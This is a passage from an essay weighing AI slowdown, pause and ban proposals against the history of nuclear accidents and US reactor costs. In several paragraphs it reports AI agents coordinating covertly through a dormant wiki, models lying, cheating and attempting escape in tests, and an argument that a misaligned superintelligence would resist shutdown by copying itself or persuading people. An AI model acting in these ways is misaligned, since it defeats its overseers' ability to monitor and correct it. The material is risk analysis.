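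His main competitors responded favorably to his September essay. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company was considering slowing down. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies had already signed a letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that society may need the option to buy time "to realize AI's potential" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

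The signatories often want something modest. One of them, the policy writer Dean Ball, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. But they do not all share the letter's reasoning. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, signed it but wrote that preventing a catastrophe that kills many people is a much more pressing reason than realising AI's potential. He puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. Someone with that estimate would want to slow down even if an accident caused no backlash.

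### Whether a backlash would last long enough

For those who do rely on backlash, the argument works only if an accident holds the industry back for many years. With the invented numbers above, the delay has to exceed 10 years before haste stops saving time on average, and some famous accidents have caused much shorter delays. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing all seven people aboard, and NASA grounded its shuttles for two years and eight months. If a serious AI accident caused a delay of that length, haste would still gain almost nine months on average.

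An accident can also damage one company without harming its rivals. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber stopped its road tests for about nine months and later sold its self-driving division. Its competitor Waymo opened a paid self-driving taxi service later in 2018.

Reactors and airships are also a biased sample. People cite them because they declined, whereas the aircraft, car and drug industries have survived many deadly accidents. We need to know how often a serious accident sets an industry back by a decade or more, and we cannot estimate that from two or three memorable cases.

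The executives in Curi's article expected a fierce reaction. They assumed Democrats would do well in the November midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down, but thought politicians would find this hard because the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download many capable models.

A backlash could also delay AI by years without halting it. Rules that halved the rate of progress for 20 years would set AI back 10 years. Advocates of speed themselves give a reason to expect such rules to last. If Devanney is right about the regulatory ratchet, one accident could slow AI long after the public had stopped thinking about the accident. Anyone who blames the ratchet for the decline of nuclear power therefore has a strong reason to want AI companies to avoid accidents.

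### Reducing risk or managing appearances

If public reaction is what slows an industry, a company can protect itself by preventing accidents or by hiding them, and hiding them is often cheaper. The title of Gardels (2026), *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, suggests that honesty may even backfire. Ball describes a case in which OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki to coordinate with one another, which the public learned only after independent researchers discovered it. Amodei admits that with Anthropic's own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

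The industry's preparations for a catastrophe raise a similar doubt. Curi found that the preparations focus mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to afterwards. That might lead to better laws, but it does little to make a catastrophe less likely.

Concealment can also make the eventual backlash worse. If the nuclear industry lied about its accident rate, as Devanney says, each accident showed the public that it had been misled. A company that hides small failures also keeps its competitors from learning how to avoid them.

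Critics suspect pacing is partly for show. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but notes that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race and was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Amodei himself says coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Karpf expects outside evaluators to become too close to the companies unless the government enforces their role, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

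In November, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If there are six more generations of models once recursive self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would total 12 weeks, a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei says would make a real difference.

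One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether a safety measure would still be worth taking if the public never heard of it. Sealing a test environment so that models cannot reach the internet would be, as would a delay that gives researchers time to find and fix a fault, but briefing Congress on how careful the company is would not. Reporting a near-miss to competitors would also be worth doing, but a company that cares mainly about avoiding a backlash will be tempted not to, because the report may frighten the public.

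## The case for stopping or pausing: some accidents allow no second try

The break-even condition treats an accident as a delay from which the industry recovers. Advocates of a pause or a ban object that the worst AI accident would allow no recovery, because it would kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the choice to a taxi ride. A family's taxi is approaching a bridge that has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Hardly anyone would accept, even to save an hour.

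People who hold this view consider a backlash that shuts the industry down for 20 years a much smaller loss, and some would welcome it.

No policy brings the risk of extinction to zero, so people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, proposed a limit in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, they should accept at most a one in 100 million chance of extinction, and perhaps one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

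That implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is small compared with the 25% chance of catastrophic harm that Amodei has given. But reactors have never come close to Russell's standard either. Devanney's estimate of one major accident per 3,000 reactor-years is more than 3,000 times what that standard allows. Many countries kept their reactors anyway because they could tolerate the accidents. The case for a pause therefore depends on whether an AI accident could be impossible to recover from.

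### Why recovery might be impossible

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how people could lose control of it. Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so they don't know which goal the model has learned. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. It could copy itself to other computers or talk people into leaving it on. Even without hating anyone, it could do serious harm by taking resources that people need to live.

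A wrecked reactor is dangerous, but it doesn't work against the people trying to contain it. Even after Chernobyl, other countries could study what went wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that AI developers could learn even from a smaller accident. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they describe the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. By contrast, when a model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside. Companies do investigate incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but a record of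 what the agents did does not explain why their training led them to do it.

The likelihood of all this is still a matter of opinion. In a survey that Katja Grace cited in 2022, the typical AI researcher gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Russell thinks safe superintelligence is possible but that the industry isn't on the path to it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million has little reason to want a pause.

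### From a six-month pause to a ban

Before 2023, even people who feared extinction from AI seldom proposed slowing it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described their usual plan as building a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one. She found it odd that they thought this feasible but dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious. She tentatively concluded that slowing down was probably a good idea and that people should at least think about it.

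Three months later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said companies and outside experts should use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies refused to pause. More than 31,000 people signed it, but according to The Decoder it had no effect on the industry's pace.

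In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political opponents Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

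The ban is narrower than the pause, because it exempts models that aren't likely to lead to superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, expected that a reasonable version would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. Russell told reporters that it was just a demand for adequate safety measures, not really a ban "in the usual sense". That view was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now that AI systems help build their successors.

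The ban could also last much longer than six months. The statement doesn't specify what evidence would satisfy the scientists or how many would have to agree, so a minority could block a consensus for decades. Devanney's complaint about ALARA, that nobody can say when operators have done enough, applies here. Supporters can answer that a vague standard is tolerable when the alternative might be extinction, but a developer who wanted to comply wouldn't know what standard to meet.

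Newer proposals place more emphasis on a coordinated slowdown. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular YouTube creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence.

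### Nuclear power as proof of restraint

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. She offers the list in answer to a common objection to all these proposals, that AI is too valuable for anyone to refuse, so somebody will build it whatever governments do. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

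AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from Grace's own research group, develops the nuclear example. It defines a resisted temptation as a technology that someone gave up, despite having reason to expect large gains, because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The clearest case is Italy, where 70–80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side in a referendum after Chernobyl, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government called this a terrible mistake and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, after Fukushima. AI Impacts concludes that technological development is not inevitable, because political decisions can determine whether a country uses a technology.

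AI Impacts largely agrees with advocates of speed that changing rules made new reactors unaffordable in the United States. It estimates that this restraint on nuclear power causes thousands or tens of thousands of American deaths a year. Andreessen sees a loss on that scale as the reason never to repeat such restraint, while advocates of a pause see it as evidence of how much a country will give up when it fears a technology, even if the fear is exaggerated.

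The American case is weaker evidence of deliberate restraint than the Italian one because no American government decided to stop building reactors. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists intended the rising costs or whether the regulator had poor incentives. Governments that want to restrain AI can't count on regulators to raise its costs unintentionally.

A bigger difficulty is that France went on to produce about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and China and India are still building reactors. Italy's refusal of nuclear power protected Italians from accidents at Italian plants whatever France did, but refusing to build superintelligence would not protect them from one built in another country. The nuclear precedent shows that some countries will give up a profitable technology, but a ban on superintelligence would require every country capable of building it to give it up.

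Human genetic engineering, also on Grace's list, is a better example of worldwide restraint. Hardly any country pursues it, even though it might make a nation more competitive, and this restraint didn't require a treaty. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies in China. But a country would have to wait a generation for any advantage from edited babies, whereas an AI company can sell a new model within months.

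### Hoping for a warning shot

If governments won't act until something goes wrong, a limited disaster might save people from a larger one. Russell says the head of a leading AI company told him so in private. Russell told Whitworth that the executive believed a rival would replace any company that left the race, that only governments could end the race, and that they would not do so without "a Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive thought this was "the best we can hope for". Russell told the same story in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* and Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*.

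This account is second-hand. Russell won't name the executive, so nobody can check the remark or its context, and all three interviews that report it rely on Russell. He also campaigns for the regulation that the story supports. Still, the remark fits what executives have said openly. Russell notes in Noema that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else did.

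"Chernobyl-scale" may also understate what the executive had in mind. Russell's examples include a small engineered pandemic, a war that AI provokes by manipulating opinion, and an attack on financial markets that causes a global recession. He thinks such events could kill thousands or millions of people, while projections for Chernobyl range from about 4,000 to 16,000 deaths.

Simple arithmetic makes the hope look reasonable. The world has about 8 billion people, so a disaster that killed a million of them would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. But the same arithmetic would justify causing the disaster, which almost nobody accepts. It also assumes that the disaster would make extinction less likely, when it could make extinction more likely.

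Yudkowsky and Soares, who strongly favor a halt, warn against waiting for such an event. They argue that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would come from a weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson from that warning. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, AI companies might argue that the world quickly needed better AI to defend against the next one. Investigators might also be unable to show that AI had played a part.

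Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a wasted warning is COVID-19. Scientists still debate whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. As of August 2025, this research continued largely unrestricted. The 2023 pause letter had listed it among the technologies that society had already paused, which suggests that some pauses don't last. A shock also tends to help whoever has a plan ready, and the plan may have little to do with the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States answered the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to.

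The game-theory paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and predicts that a warning shot could speed up the race unless it led to rules that made developers pay for the harm they cause.

An executive who hopes for a disaster also differs from a bystander who thinks one might do some good, because the executive's own company might cause it, and the hope gives the company a reason to tolerate lax safety. An executive who believes the danger is that great can say so publicly, with evidence, without anyone having to die. In Fortune (2026), Russell himself says governments should step in now, and accuses them of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

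Researchers may be able to provide a warning without a disaster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether they could set up controlled scenarios convincing enough to serve as warning shots. A staged escape from a sealed test network would be one example. But laboratory results are easy to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2025 that models had already lied, cheated and tried to escape in tests, and that the response had been "a collective shrug". The calls for a slower pace in 2026 suggest that real incidents, even ones that killed nobody, have had more effect.

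### Would a pause make things worse?

The most common objection to a pause is that the most careful developers would obey it and the least careful would carry on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2022, writing that if Anthropic and DeepMind held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He takes this as a reason to stop everyone, and the 2023 letter likewise asked for a verifiable pause that included "all key actors".

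Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the winner of the race may be the AI itself, and then a country gains nothing by building it first. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, one side can pull ahead and come out stronger. She adds that if American officials would slow down but for China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, though they doubt that states would accept the monitoring an agreement needs. Grace's argument also requires both governments to believe that the danger is real, because a government that thinks it can control a superintelligence will still have a reason to build it first.

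A pause might also lead to a dangerous jump when it ended. If the computing power a company can buy for a given sum doubles every two years, and developers pause for six years while chipmakers carry on, the same budget would then buy eight times as much. A company could train a far more capable model in one step, skipping several generations of models that developers would otherwise have built and could have studied. Grace accepts that steady progress may be safer for this reason, and says she knows of no decisive analysis either way.

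Advocates of a pause can reply that governments should limit chips as well as training, then raise the limit gradually. Grace lists controls on chip production and sales among the ways to slow AI down. This would prevent the jump, but researchers would keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run such improvements would let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Governments would therefore have to tighten the limit on computing power every year or restrict research as well.

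Grace thinks even a delay of a few years could be worthwhile, because it would give safety researchers more time and because politics can change quickly, as it did when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. She also rejects the worry that ignorant officials would write bad rules, since bad rules usually slow an industry down, and slowing AI down is the goal. Her argument is strange beside Devanney's because it treats his main complaint about regulators as an advantage.

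Grace argued in 2022 that narrower systems, built for tasks such as medical research, could deliver much of AI's benefit without the danger, in reply to the objection that a pause would delay those benefits. The 2025 statement's organisers also say that useful AI tools could continue. Since then, it has become harder to distinguish a tool from a dangerous system. Axios reported in September 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, and a strict ban might well cover such models.

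Whether it is worth hurrying depends on how much this raises the risk of extinction, and a rough threshold can be calculated. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Getting advanced AI a year sooner, even if it prevented all of those deaths, would on average kill more people than it saved if it raised the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the increase were smaller, going ahead could be better for people alive today, but anyone who also counts future generations would accept much less risk.

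Some critics fear that a pause would never end. Grace finds this so implausible that she struggles to answer it. But Italy gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl, and 25 years later its voters rejected its return. Advocates of a pause use this example to show that restraint is possible, but it also shows how long restraint can last. A pause with a fixed length, like the one in the 2023 letter, would at least force governments to decide again when it expired. The 2025 statement would keep its ban in place until scientists and the public agreed to lift it.

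## Did accidents stop nuclear power?

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident made unfinished plants more expensive and turned many people against nuclear power, but weak demand for electricity and rising construction costs had already caused much of the industry's decline. Accidents did far more to curb nuclear power in Italy, Germany and Japan.

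### Orders, cancellations and completions

According to *Three Strikes and Out?* (Ebinger 2016), a New Jersey utility ordered the first commercial-scale American plant in 1963. Orders then grew quickly. The table groups annual figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, the official US record. A reactor needs a full-power licence to run normally, so the licences show roughly when utilities finished their plants.

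| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences issued | Reactors licensed to run at the end of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1953–65 | 29 | 0 | 14 | 13 |
| 1966–70 | 88 | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 | 38 | 55 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 17 | 70 |
| 1979–85 | 0 | 62 | 28 | 96 |
| 1986–96 | 0 | 9 | 23 | 109 |

Reactor orders peaked at 42 in 1973, then fell to 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975. Utilities ordered two reactors in 1978 and none for decades afterwards, so almost all of the decline came before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. The boom of the early 1970s makes the decline look steeper, but orders in 1975–78 still averaged only about three a year, more than 80% below the 1966–70 average.

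Utilities also began cancelling reactors early. They cancelled 124 in all, 53 of them (43%) before the end of 1978. Hultman and Koomey (2013) put the share at 40% in *Three Mile Island* and argue that the industry already faced serious economic problems. Koomey and Hultman (2011) write in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

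Three Mile Island could still have led utilities to abandon reactors already on order. At the end of 1978, 125 of the reactors on order had no full-power licence. Utilities later finished 51 of them and cancelled 71, and the other three were still incomplete in 2003. The accident therefore stopped at most 74 of the 125, and the true number must be much lower, because utilities were already cancelling reactors before it happened.

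In the four years before 1979, utilities cancelled 37 reactors, or 22% of those unfinished at the start of 1975. In the next four years they cancelled 48, or 38% of those unfinished at the start of 1979. At the earlier rate they would have cancelled about 28, which leaves roughly 20 cancellations to explain. Possible explanations include the accident, the deep recession and the very high interest rates in those years.

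### Why utilities stopped ordering

Koomey and Hultman put most weight on slower growth in demand. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, then by about 3% a year after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. Over the ten years a plant might take to build, demand nearly doubles at 7% a year but rises by only 34% at 3%. A utility that had planned for the faster rate would need about a third of the extra power it expected.

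Utilities usually keep 15–20% more capacity than they need to meet peak demand. In 1974 their margin rose to 27%, and a year later it reached 35%. From then until 1984 it never fell below 30%, and at its highest it was 41%. With that much spare capacity, utilities had little reason to order any large plant. The margin jumped in the same two years that reactor orders collapsed, five years before the accident.

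Interest rates explain the collapse less well. They peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, when orders had already stopped. High inflation in the 1970s also reduced the real burden of debt. The Energy Information Administration's 1986 study *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* notes that the real rate on reactor loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Real rates were high only after that. Expensive borrowing therefore helps explain why utilities abandoned half-built plants in the early 1980s, but not why they stopped ordering new ones in 1975.

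PURPA, a law passed in 1978, opened the electricity business to independent producers. In the new markets, investors bore the risk of cost overruns, which utilities had usually been able to pass on to their customers. Independent producers' output rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. The law came too late to cause the fall in reactor orders, but it made a recovery harder.

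Opposition to reactors was also affecting costs before the Three Mile Island accident. In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, a thesis submitted six months before the accident, Cohen (1979) studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation in licensing had a major effect on costs. Cohen blamed the regulators' inability to settle certain issues.

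### How expensive reactors had become by 1979

The energy analyst Charles Komanoff compared the costs of completed nuclear and coal plants in his 1981 book "Power Plant Cost Escalation". Both kinds of plant faced the same inflation and similar wages and interest rates, so the comparison helps separate nuclear power's own problems from those of the whole economy. Reactors cost more to build than coal plants but less to fuel. Komanoff (1985) estimates in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* that reactors could compete if they cost no more than 1.2 to 1.4 times as much to build.

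That ratio was 1.05 for plants finished in 1971 and 1.5 for plants finished in 1978, even though many of the later coal plants included expensive pollution controls. By this measure, new reactors already cost more than new coal plants before the accident. Komanoff predicted a ratio of 1.75 to 2.65 for the mid-to-late 1980s, and in 1985 he reported that plants built in that decade were averaging 2.0 to 2.5.

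The industry disputed Komanoff's forecast. In the Christian Science Monitor's *King Coal* (1981), a spokesman said that reactor costs would level off and that Komanoff had underestimated the cost of coal. The engineer Doan Phung complained in *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs* that critics like Komanoff ignored rising costs throughout the economy. But the comparison with coal already accounts for those increases, and reactor costs kept climbing.

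Although Komanoff was a critic of the industry, he agrees with Devanney that one of the main causes was new and more strictly applied safety requirements, which added work to plants already under construction. Komanoff also blames managers who failed to cope. They disagree mainly about whether the requirements were worth it.

The government's 1986 study examined 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. Their cost, including interest and in 1982 dollars, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the earliest group to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. Three quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land. The rest came from interest and rising prices for labour and materials, so interest rates cannot be the main reason reactors became so expensive.

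Reactors begun in 1974–75 took an average of 11 years to build, so their cost includes whatever Three Mile Island added. Reactors begun in 1968–69 are a better guide to costs before the accident, because on average they opened in about 1977. Excluding interest, they cost 70% more than reactors begun two years earlier.

Management also made a large difference to costs. Utilities that ran their own construction projects built reactors for about 35% less than utilities that hired outside managers, although the same federal agency regulated both. The Energy Information Administration could not separate the effects of changing rules and poor management on the overall cost increase, because projects with one problem tended to have the other. Koomey and Hultman add that builders often started with as little as 10% of the design finished, which made expensive changes more likely.

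Utilities had badly underestimated what reactors would cost. They first expected those begun in 1974–75 to cost $615 per kilowatt before interest, but the final figure was $2,346. Some of the early orders were therefore mistakes that utilities would probably have regretted even without an accident.

### What drove the overruns

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. In other industries, costs usually fall with experience. Even among plants with the same standard reactor, the first was the cheapest in three out of four cases.

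The researchers then divided the cost of one common design into 61 parts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase. Regulation may have contributed to these costs, because new rules create a lot of indirect work. A government database from 1988 lists the spread of safety rules as a cause, along with rework, rushed engineering and low morale.

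To estimate the role of safety rules more directly, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure meant to keep radioactive material inside after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the rise to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work, about 30% to research and redesign, and about 40% to other falls in productivity. Workers at several plants were idle for three quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

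The 30% figure probably understates what regulation cost, since some of the redesign was also for safety. It covers only the direct cost of a structure that made up 3–4% of the cost of a plant, and sorting the causes required considerable judgement. The figures also begin in 1976, after orders had collapsed. Still, they suggest that safety rules explain a significant part of the rise in costs, but not all of it.

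### Was the United States unusual?

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collects costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Earlier research had concentrated on the United States and France. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries than in those two, and they fell in South Korea. The paper concludes that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive as countries build more of it.

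Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the study leaves out interest and uses selectively chosen data. Leaving out interest makes slow projects look cheaper than they were. If a plant costs $1 billion before interest, the builder spends the money evenly, and loans cost 10% a year, interest adds about $220 million when construction takes five years and about $780 million when it takes twelve.

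Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that their critics had mixed up different questions, such as whether reactors become more expensive over time and whether each one exceeds its budget. Both sides have a point. Costs without interest are the better test of whether reactors became harder to build, but a utility deciding whether to order one has to count the interest too. The criticism weakens the comparison of total costs between countries, but it doesn't remove the contrast between the United States and South Korea.

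Nordhaus blames Three Mile Island for much of the American cost increase. He wrote in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that costs "went through the roof" for plants under construction when the accident happened. A chart in the American Enterprise Institute's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* supports him. Some of those plants took 13 to 17 years to build and cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while French costs rose more modestly.

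The amount of steel and concrete that American workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC demanded more documentation and stationed inspectors at building sites. Costs were already rising before the accident, and it probably made them rise faster.

### How Three Mile Island changed opinion

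In a CBS News and New York Times poll from July 1977, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants. Approval fell to 46% in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, and was 34% after Chernobyl. The timing leaves little doubt that Three Mile Island caused most of the first drop, though probably not all of it.

"The China Syndrome", a thriller about a reactor accident, opened in cinemas 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In the film, a stuck gauge misleads the operators about the water level, and the power company hides safety faults. One character warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. The film gave people a frightening way to understand the news of the real accident, but polls cannot separate the film's influence from the accident's.

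*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) recounts how the authorities made matters worse by contradicting themselves. On Wednesday morning the state's lieutenant governor announced that everything was under control, but that afternoon he complained that the company had given him conflicting information. On Thursday an NRC official said the danger to people outside the plant was over. On Friday, after NRC staff misunderstood a radiation reading, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

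Over the weekend, officials disagreed about whether a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor might explode. There was too little oxygen for that, but many families had already fled. Koomey and Hultman think the loss of credibility did lasting damage because the industry had told the public that such an accident couldn't happen. The industry had already lost credibility in 1975, when a fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and again when three General Electric nuclear engineers joined the anti-nuclear movement.

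But public approval had not been enough to keep the industry growing. In 1977, when 69% of Americans wanted more reactors, utilities ordered four and cancelled ten. The loss of support after 1979 may have prevented a recovery, but it cannot explain the collapse, which happened earlier.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) give the accident a much larger role. They compare the United States with a weighted mix of other countries and conclude that without the accident, the country might now have about 200 more reactors. But fewer than 75 of the reactors on order at the end of 1978 were never finished, so more than 125 of the missing reactors would have had to come from new orders, at a time when utilities were placing two a year. The comparison is also poor if American utilities already had more spare capacity and faster-rising costs than utilities in the other countries.

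### How many reactors did Chernobyl prevent?

The best-known estimate of Chernobyl's effect on nuclear power comes from *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary paper on 34 countries that have had nuclear plants. It compares how fast each country's number of working reactors grew before and after 1986. Growth fell by an average of about 0.3 reactors per country per year. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that adds up to a loss of 389 reactors, compared with the 441 now operating worldwide. Nearly all of the loss was in democracies.

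The number depends on what the calculation accounts for. If it includes countries' wealth or their existing trends, the estimated drop in growth is 0.6 to 0.7 reactors a year, and the same multiplication gives a loss of roughly 790 to 880 reactors.

Counting working reactors can also mislead, because they open about a decade after a utility orders them. American reactors begun in 1974–75 were due to open around the time of Chernobyl, and few others were left to finish after them. The American fleet would have stopped growing soon afterwards even without the accident.

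The same delay explains why Three Mile Island seems to have had surprisingly little effect on construction, which is how the economist Alex Tabarrok reads the paper's graphs in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024). The number of American reactors kept rising until the late 1980s because utilities had ordered the new ones before the slump.

Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 lost reactors in the United States to Chernobyl. By the time of the accident, American utilities had not ordered a reactor for more than seven years. At the end of 1985 they had 35 reactors on order that did not yet have a full-power licence, and 23 of those later received one, so Chernobyl could have ended at most 12 existing orders. The other 160 or so are reactors that utilities might have ordered later if costs and demand had improved and Chernobyl had not happened.

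Another explanation for the slowdown is that nuclear power had already reached most of its best markets. IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University in Sweden, describes a study of the 70 largest countries, which found that nearly every rich or large country with fast-growing electricity demand introduced nuclear power from the 1960s to the 1980s, except those with huge fossil fuel resources. By the 1990s, few such countries were left. This mainly explains why so few additional countries adopted nuclear power, but slower growth also reduced the need for more reactors in countries that already had them.

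### How an accident can change policy

The political part of the Chernobyl study is more convincing than its total. Makarin and colleagues examined about 37,000 votes that members of the US Congress cast on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, members voted for nuclear power less often when they received more money from fossil fuel companies, especially when the vote was close. They had not done so before the accident. Fossil fuel companies' donations also rose by about 40% relative to other companies' in the election cycle that included the accident, although the statistical evidence for that rise is weak.

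Newspapers show a similar pattern. Those that depended more on fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles after Chernobyl, but not before.

In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to make more speeches against nuclear power, but MPs sponsored by other unions did not. The miners' MPs also did not start talking more about health or clean air. Both findings make a general concern for safety a less likely explanation. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, also found a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

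These results suggest that an accident helps groups that already want to stop a technology. They do not measure how many reactors the lobbying prevented, and the United States had few new projects left to stop.

Sweden offers cleaner evidence that Chernobyl itself changed votes. Fallout landed unevenly across the country, mostly because of where it happened to rain. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that areas with more fallout voted more for the Green Party, even after accounting for their earlier views on nuclear power. The Greens entered parliament in 1988.

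### Same news, different outcomes

If accidents were enough to end nuclear power, most countries would have reacted in much the same way.

| Country | Who built the reactors | Response to the accidents | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | One state-owned utility, using standard designs | Kept building after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | About 70% of its electricity came from nuclear power |
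| Germany | Several large utilities | Opened no new reactors after 1989; closed eight soon after Fukushima | Closed the last three in 2023 |
| Italy | A state-owned utility | Voted against nuclear power after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima | No working reactors since 1990 |
| Japan | Regional utilities with government support | Kept building after the first two accidents; shut down every reactor after Fukushima | Had restarted 14 by the end of 2024 |
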